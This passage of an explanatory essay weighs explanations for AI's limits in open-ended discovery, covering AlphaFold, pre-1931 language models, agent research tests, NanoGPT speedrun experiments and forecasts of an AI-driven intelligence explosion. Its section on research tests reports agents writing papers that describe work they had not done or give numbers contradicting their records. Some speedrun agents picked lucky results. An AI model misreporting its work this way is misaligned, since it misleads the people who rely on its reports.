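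Difficulty in checking results, missing data and slow experiments can't explain this limit, because a computer can generate a curve and test it. Better data efficiency might help a little by directing the search towards promising curves. But Blair Butler, who worked with Combes, thinks that settling whether ranks are bounded will take a genuinely new idea. This fits the view that models lack some kind of reasoning, but it is weak support, because people haven't had the idea either, and if ranks are bounded, no method can exceed the bound.

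### Why there are so few AlphaFolds

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is the best-known success of AI in experimental science. It learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held fewer than 200,000 measured structures. Laboratories had spent about fifty years and tens of billions of dollars measuring them. The archive was also unusually tidy. Every entry lists the positions of atoms, which can be compared across laboratories, and journals generally required researchers to deposit their structures before publishing.

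The field also had a good test. In CASP, a competition held every two years, entrants predicted protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet released. AlphaFold therefore had a fixed goal, a large curated dataset and a reliable way to check predictions.

Few fields have all three. Two laboratories that study the same cells may use different nutrients, temperatures and measurements, and they often don't publish failed experiments. A model that reads all their papers gets the conclusions without most of the data behind them. The problem is missing data, and a more data-efficient model couldn't recover measurements that nobody kept.

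AlphaFold's success also depended on biological knowledge that its designers built in, because 200,000 examples is very little by the standards of language models. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so AlphaFold compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives to find such pairs. It also represents the relation between every pair of building blocks directly, because blocks far apart in the chain can end up side by side. These assumptions reduced the number of structures it needed for training. AlphaFold 3 could drop some of these assumptions, partly because it also trained on its predecessor's predictions.

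AlphaFold is therefore evidence for two explanations. It would have had too little to learn from without the Protein Data Bank, and even that data might not have been enough without a data-efficient design.

### Trials behind recent laboratory results

AI systems now also choose experiments themselves. The table gives the number of trials behind three laboratory results described earlier.

| Result | Trials | Goal set by people |
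|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo: cheaper cell-free protein production | About 36,000 mixtures, in six rounds | Lowest cost per gram |
| Claude: small proteins that attach to a target | 1,320 designs | Attach to the target |
| PoLARIS: lead-free nanomaterials | 120 experiments | Greater brightness |

These numbers differ by a factor of 300, but they mostly reflect how many trials each team had the resources to run, not how many the AI needed. To measure the AI's data efficiency, a team would have to give experts or a standard statistical method the same number of trials on the same problem.

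All three results are also optimizations. People chose the goal and the measurement, and the system searched for a better recipe or design. A laboratory equivalent of the hypercubes would be a system that detected an unexpected effect in its data and changed the question it was investigating. Google's prototype did detect that its apparent success with myoglobin was false, but correcting an error while pursuing a given goal is a smaller step.

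### Asking old texts for new discoveries

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a popular test case because Einstein had so little data to go on. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind uses it to argue that language models lack abduction, the ability to propose an explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy thinks they have mastered induction, which infers a rule from many cases, and are quickly mastering deduction, which applies a rule to a case. He concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it couldn't have proposed those assumptions.

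The argument starts from the fact that training adjusts a model when its predictions are wrong. Before Einstein, however, Newton's theory made almost no detectable errors. The main exception was a small drift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. According to The Decoder's summary, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, a system trained to reduce error would probably have added the planet too. Einstein instead imagined what a person would feel in free fall or in an accelerating lift. Zahavy suggests that models could make similar leaps if they could simulate such situations in physically accurate world models.

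Zahavy's explanation overlaps with the data-efficiency one, because a learner that reaches the right theory from a few odd facts is, by definition, extremely data-efficient. The two explanations lead to different remedies. Zahavy thinks models need a different mechanism, whereas a better version of existing training might be enough if the problem were only slow learning.

Researchers have begun to test this by training models only on old texts. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model on everything known by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Zhang describes an early attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla, whose model learned from texts written before 1900. Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift and descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect,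 in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One output suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model usually failed and mostly imitated the language of old physics books.

A larger model called talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of text published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, propose asking such models to come up with later inventions, such as Turing's theoretical computer of 1936 or the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942. They have already tried a more modest test, in which they put a few Python programs in the prompt and asked models that had never read about digital computers to write new ones. The models solved some of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. This is a useful test of data efficiency because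 it shows what a model can learn from a few examples in a field that its pretraining didn't cover. But most new fields don't allow 100 attempts at a problem with an automatic check on each.

A success on such a test would be hard to trust because later knowledge leaks into old texts. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie had picked up facts about the Second World War and the United Nations despite a filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A right answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak. Starting from a modern model doesn't avoid the problem, because *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling it to ignore later knowledge doesn't work reliably.

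A failure is also hard to interpret. The largest K2 model learned from 58 times as many tokens as talkie, and talkie's text is poorer. When talkie's makers trained models on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages, they got only 30% of the performance they got from human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A modern model of talkie's size wouldn't make great discoveries either, so we can learn little from the failures so far about what a leading model could do with the knowledge of 1911.

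Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues avoided both problems by using simulated planets. According to Zhang, they gave a model data from several planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and tested whether it had learned the law of gravity. It had learned a different, incorrect law for each system. Simulated orbits are exact and quick to generate, so neither noise nor slow experiments can explain the failure. It shows that a model can find patterns in its data without finding the simple rule behind them, a rule that would let it predict a new system from a few observations.

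Mullainathan is more positive about mathematics. He called the solution of the Erdős problem real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and didn't just search by brute force. He added that the solution drew on ideas already in the literature.

### When trials are left over

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will limit how fast it changes society. In medicine, they accept that clinical trials are a bottleneck, but treat this as the start of the analysis because computer simulations or better regulation might speed up drug testing. On this view, institutions cause some of the slowness of experiments, and better learning won't change that.

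Part of their evidence comes from tests of whether agents can do research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes one such test. A team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their research questions, gave the questions to agents, and had the researchers review the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

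The agents had trials left when they stopped. They ran hundreds of experiments but spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 model-usage budgets, and one stopped seven hours early. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. When their own reviews found faults, they added caveats and carried on. More trials wouldn't have helped them, so poor judgment is a better explanation here than scarcity. Poor judgment and poor data efficiency overlap, though, because an agent that abandons a good idea after one bad test has learned the wrong lesson from that test.

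This evidence is limited to two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Newer models may also do better. But other tests support the same conclusion. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on questions from scientists at US national laboratories, who listed the conditions a good paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met them all, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. An agent that invents an experiment gets no information from it, so these failures have little to do with how much agents learn from each trial. They are more consistent with papers being hard to check, since training can then reward a paper for looking convincing.

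Even a good automatic test isn't always enough for agents to make a discovery. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation method, which the agents had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gains, although the agents could measure their results and used thousands of dollars of computing.

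### Do more capable models simply need fewer trials?

Data efficiency may be part of capability. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, newer models need fewer moves to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games, and laboratories need fewer tests to find a working protein among Claude Mythos 5.1's designs. If greater capability always brings faster learning, developers can't improve one without the other, and it makes little sense to ask which is the real limit.

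Making each proposal ten times as likely to work raises the chance of a first success about as much as running ten times as many trials. With 200 assays and proposals that work 0.1% of the time, a laboratory has an 18% chance of at least one success. Raising the success rate to 1% increases that chance to about 87%, and running 2,000 assays with the original model has nearly the same effect. A laboratory that sees only the final result can't tell whether its model learned quickly or started with more knowledge.

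Over a longer project, a model that learns quickly can overtake one that starts with more knowledge. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 assays per round. The knowledgeable model has a 5% success rate and never improves, while the fast learner starts at 1% but doubles its rate each round. After three rounds, the knowledgeable model has about three successes and the fast learner has one or two. After six rounds, the knowledgeable model has about six and the fast learner about 13. Data efficiency in the narrow sense is this rate of improvement, and it matters more when a project allows more rounds.

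Models can be strong on one measure and weak on the other. Claude Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 carried over only partly to unfamiliar puzzle games, and general language models made limited use of earlier results in the CRISPR and simulated protein experiments. So greater capability seems to reduce the number of trials a model needs, but mostly in fields close to what it has already learned. Open-ended discovery often happens outside those fields, where a model has to rely more on what it learns from each trial.

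### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Comparing whole fields can't show which explanation is right. Mathematics has easier checks, faster trials and better records than medicine, so every explanation except missing reasoning predicts that AI will do better in mathematics. A comparison that changes one factor and holds the others fixed is more informative.

Researchers could give an AI system and a group of experts the same past results and the same 200 assays. If the experts found more, missing data and slow experiments couldn't explain the difference. Recording the success rate in every round would show whether the experts started with better guesses or learned faster. Both would start with prior knowledge, the experts from years of experience and the model from pretraining.

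Researchers could test the role of checking by keeping the number of trials fixed and letting specialists comment on an agent's interim results. If the agents then produced good papers, they must have lacked a reliable judge before. In the tests by AI as Normal Technology, however, the agents had already found many of the faults through their own reviews and still didn't fix them. This suggests that better checking alone wouldn't be enough.

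Poor data efficiency and missing reasoning are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because under either one, experts would beat the AI when trials are scarce. Their predictions differ only when trials are unlimited, which in practice requires a simulation. Researchers could repeat the test with simulated planets while steadily increasing the number of planetary systems. If the model eventually found the law of gravity, it would be a slow learner. If its predictions kept improving but it still used a different law for each system, more data of the same kind would not fix the problem.

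## Could AI that automates AI research remove the limit?

If models learn too slowly from scarce trials, AI systems might invent a faster learning method, which developers could then use in fields where trials are expensive. AI research takes place mostly on computers, so AI systems can do more of it than of biology or business.

### A learning algorithm from a data centre

Forethought expects AI progress to go through three phases. First, developers scale up current methods until AI systems match people at AI research, meaning a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. A software intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster inside data centres. Finally, the improved systems learn thousands of real jobs.

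With today's algorithms, the last phase would take millions of recorded attempts at every job. But Forethought expects the second phase to produce an algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, which human learning shows is possible. Automated researchers could look for such an algorithm in training from scratch, in-context learning, synthetic data or a new approach. Forethought is least sure about training from scratch, because it is unclear how much more data-efficient it has become.

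The argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm can train a network to master either game. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory. An algorithm that learns quickly on digital tasks would therefore probably learn quickly on real-world tasks too, even if the network it first trained were useless for them.

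### Two slowdowns

Forethought expects two data shortages to slow an intelligence explosion. The first is a shortage of text about new techniques. Models learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. When an AI system invents something equally important, there will be only a few AI-written papers about it. Models learn facts poorly from so few documents, so adding those papers to the next model's training data won't be enough. Developers would have to generate many varied examples or improve the learning method first, and this would slow down research, including research on data efficiency.

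The second shortage is of high-quality training data. Developers now improve their data largely by collecting knowledge from people. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they will have to create better examples themselves, which takes more thought and computation. Forethought doesn't expect progress to stop there, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. In many areas, training data is already close to the level of the best experts, so if progress there hasn't slowed, this shortage probably has only a small effect.

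Neither shortage would necessarily stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before. But if the slowdown doubles with each advance, so that they take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, every advance takes 18 months and progress doesn't accelerate. Forethought assumes that the slowdown stays about the same, because every new technique starts without human writing about it.

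Forethought would be surprised if the two slowdowns together made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgment, not a calculation, and it covers only the second phase. Forethought accepts that data shortages could significantly delay the first phase, because there is plenty of data on coding but much less on research taste.

### Where there is nothing to learn from

Reed argues that better data efficiency won't help with most tasks because the data they require doesn't exist. Even a learner that needs a thousandth as many examples as today's models still needs some. Code is unusual because a program in the training data is itself an example of programming work. For most other tasks, the training data contains only descriptions and advice. According to Reed, Claude writes well about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares this with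 training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

Reed also argues that some feedback can't exist until people react to what an AI system does. A company can't look up whether customers will buy a new product, because they haven't decided yet. Reed's own example is Twilight Imperium, a strategy game that takes about 12 hours to play. He plans for weeks before each game, and his opponents make his plans useless within about five minutes. A simulation written in a data centre would have the same problem, because its designers don't know what real customers and opponents want or know.

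Reed therefore expects AI systems to become superhuman in most fields only through slow and expensive use in the real economy. An isolated system might keep improving its benchmark scores without getting better at the work the benchmarks are supposed to measure. Reed admits that he is partly guessing about what data AI companies have.

### Judging an algorithm without its tasks

Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms is better without testing them on the real problems the algorithms are meant for. Forethought proposes developing an algorithm on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones. If an algorithm developed on mathematics and code can also learn the game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and old government computer systems, it can probably learn a real job. AI companies could also test the algorithm on a few real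 tasks and adjust it, whereas human brains evolved the ability to learn string theory without ever being tested on it.

The examples of successful transfer are a biased sample, because people tend to forget algorithms that worked in one field and failed in the next. An algorithm can also work in many fields without being the best choice in each. For example, the prompt-rewriting method GEPA beat reinforcement learning on questions about documents but not on competition mathematics, so researchers who had tested only one kind of task could have picked the wrong algorithm for the other.

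AI systems can also become familiar with tests of learning speed, as may have happened with ARC-AGI-3, so a high score can partly reflect earlier practice. Automated researchers would have to continually make new tests and keep them out of training.

However, many of the difficulties of real trials are easy to simulate. Researchers can allow an algorithm only 200 scored attempts at a set of programming problems, delay every score by ten rounds and make a fifth of the scores wrong. They can then measure accurately how much it learned by testing it on thousands of further problems. This would be a fair test of learning from a small number of slow, noisy assays, even though it involves no biology, but a poor test of learning to compete with rivals who change their behaviour. Reed's objection is therefore stronger for business and politics than for laboratory science.

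### Recording people at work

To supply missing data, Forethought suggests having 1,000 people in an occupation record their screens and wear cameras, which would produce more than 300 years of experience within four months. At 40 hours a week, that is about 690,000 hours of recordings, somewhat more than Generalist AI has collected for its robots. Paying for those hours at Mercor's average rate of $85 an hour would cost about $59 million per occupation. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on practice environments would cover about 17 occupations at that price. The real cost could be much lower, because people could record work that their employers already pay for.

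Recording people at work would fill many of the gaps Reed describes. There is little public data on how accountants close a company's monthly books, but a thousand accountants could together record about 4,000 examples in four months. The recordings wouldn't include the accountants' reasoning, but the accountants could explain it aloud or answer questions, as they do for a human trainee.

Recording helps much less when results take years. Four months of recordings wouldn't show any one drug developer taking a drug from its first human trial to approval. When only one person does a job, Forethought expects the AI system to learn it more slowly, by shadowing that person. Recordings also can't show how customers and rivals would react to a strategy that nobody has tried.

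A person who starts a company also lacks this information and learns it along the way. An AI system as data-efficient as a person could presumably do the same, and many copies could pool what they learned. Better data efficiency would reduce the number of products the system had to launch, but it would still have to wait just as long for customers to decide.

Companies may also refuse to share recordings that could help their competitors. Forethought suggests paying them well or training a separate model for each company. Separate models would protect companies' secrets but slow down learning. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Forethought and Reed both think AI systems will need new data from the real economy, but they disagree about whether collecting it will take months or much longer.

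### Better data or better algorithms

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually extend the past trend in software progress, meaning the fall in the computation developers need to reach a given capability. But better training data also reduces the computation needed. Reed cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who both attribute most of the reduction to better data rather than better algorithms. Forethought finds it quite plausible that a large fraction came from data. If so, part of the past trend depended on human experts, and automated researchers may not be able to continue it at the same rate.

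The NanoGPT speedrun helps separate the two because every entrant uses the same collection of web text. In this public contest, people race to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In an April 2026 analysis, METR classified the 77 records by where their ideas came from.

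| Source of the idea | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6 times |

The three factors multiply to give roughly the total, so large gains are possible without better data, though most of these came from applying existing ideas. Some of the gains also weren't in data efficiency, because some contributors made the code run faster on the same chips. The Slowrun record is better evidence of gains in data efficiency, though it took a lot of extra computation.

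In the speedrun's cheap experiments, people also found at least one algorithm that has worked at a far larger scale. The third record introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter updates). The developers of the language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

### Ten thousand runs for sixty steps

In spring 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect had agents attempt a version of the speedrun that measures learning more directly (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The goal is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The model and data are fixed, and entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings. If each step uses the same amount of text, a run with fewer steps uses less data.

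Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on this for two weeks, making about 10,000 training runs and using about 14,000 chip-hours. Opus cut the step count to 2,930, 2% below the human record of 2,990. The agents did well at tuning settings and combining known methods. People kept improving the record while the agents worked, and the agents built on those improvements.

When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Some promising ideas may have failed because the agents tested them badly. For example, they didn't always adjust the learning rate before rejecting a new optimizer, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped runs too early to see the final result. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Prime Intellect describes the result as closer to a lower bound on what agents can do.

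METR compared agents with people more systematically in July 2026. It interviewed two leading speedrun contributors and estimated that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then ran six models on a recent record and spent up to $10,000 on each, including experiments. A model's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same improvement. The model gives better value than the person only below that budget.

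GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. They seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR repeated their runs, so they had only selected lucky results. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Their horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
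|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents also used many more experiments than people seem to need, which suggests that they were data-inefficient researchers. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 chips. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. The two human contributors had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all of their records. One of them said that the shortage was of ideas, not computation.

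The AI models' discoveries may also transfer poorly. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected changes fitted too closely to the exact target loss, and thought most of the rest would be less useful for other models. Human contributors more often changed the architecture or the surrounding software in ways that could help elsewhere. Forethought's argument requires discoveries more like Muon than like these adjustments.

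Developers have since released much stronger models, so the horizons are probably out of date. The public speedrun results also don't show what people and agents can do together. But the agents that tried to match the self-distillation method fell far short of it. In published experiments so far, agents have improved learning algorithms slightly but have not invented one that needs far less data.

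### Large training runs are scarce trials

The agents could make thousands of attempts because the speedrun's model has only 124 million parameters. Testing a new algorithm on a model a thousand times larger, trained on a thousand times as much text, would take about a million times as much computation. Prime Intellect's runs averaged 1.4 chip-hours, so one run at the larger scale would take about 1.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost $3.5 million, and on 1,000 chips it would take 58 days. The agents' 10,000 runs together used a hundredth as much computation.

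Noise makes large tests even more expensive. METR repeated each apparent improvement in the speedrun more than 40 times to check that it was real. Forty repeats of the large run would cost $140 million. Large runs may vary less and need fewer repeats, but a developer could still afford only a few runs for each idea.

Developers therefore test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones, which can be misleading. Qin and colleagues found that repeating text helps less as models grow, so a data-saving method that works in a small test may save little in a large one. Small tests could also miss ideas that help more at larger scale. METR cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains came from such ideas, including the transformer.

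Automated AI research thus faces a milder version of the problem it is supposed to solve. Current AI systems are weak at judging ideas from a few experiments, and a system that did this well would make faster progress than one that needed thousands. But not every improvement needs a large pretraining run. METR expects developers to be able to test some improvements cheaply, such as better ways to run a finished model or train it after pretraining. It might therefore be easier to improve the data efficiency of in-context learning and RLVR than that of pretraining.

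Forethought treats the cost of experiments as a shortage of computation, not data, and leaves it out of its estimate of at most a doubling in time. Yet it says this shortage could "very plausibly" prevent an explosion. Progress accelerates only if software efficiency doubles more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. This number of doublings is called r. Forethought suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training runs stopped growing, which would halve r. An r of 1.5, for example, would fall to 0.75, and progress would slow over time.

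### Acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews. thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

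METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People still lead the research, mostly with AI as an assistant. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

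Individual productivity seems to have grown much more than overall progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. METR considers such answers very weak evidence. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates from this that researchers became more than twice as productive, provided the code is as good as before. But research doesn't speed up as much as coding if researchers must wait for experiments.

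Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this point with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. With a fixed amount of computing for experiments, doubling labour makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Twelve times the labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast, about double what METR measured. A company whose researchers had more ideas would want to buy more computing to test them. When Tadepalli allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. The exponents in his formula are assumptions, though he says his conclusion doesn't depend on this particular formula.

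Changes in training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from April 2026, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. But METR's comparison period already includes about a year of reasoning models, so the arrival of these models can't easily explain all of the later acceleration.

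METR saw no significant shortage of algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of possible shortages changed several times as it learned more. It also warns that the benchmarks may overstate real improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to verify. AI as Normal Technology accepts that AI could speed up progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but doubts that optimizing for verifiable tasks will lead to explosive progress in general.

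METR's evidence included Anthropic's historical data on data efficiency. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much data efficiency contributed. The benchmark gains don't show this either, because a company can raise its scores by giving models more practice at similar tasks, without making them learn more from each attempt.
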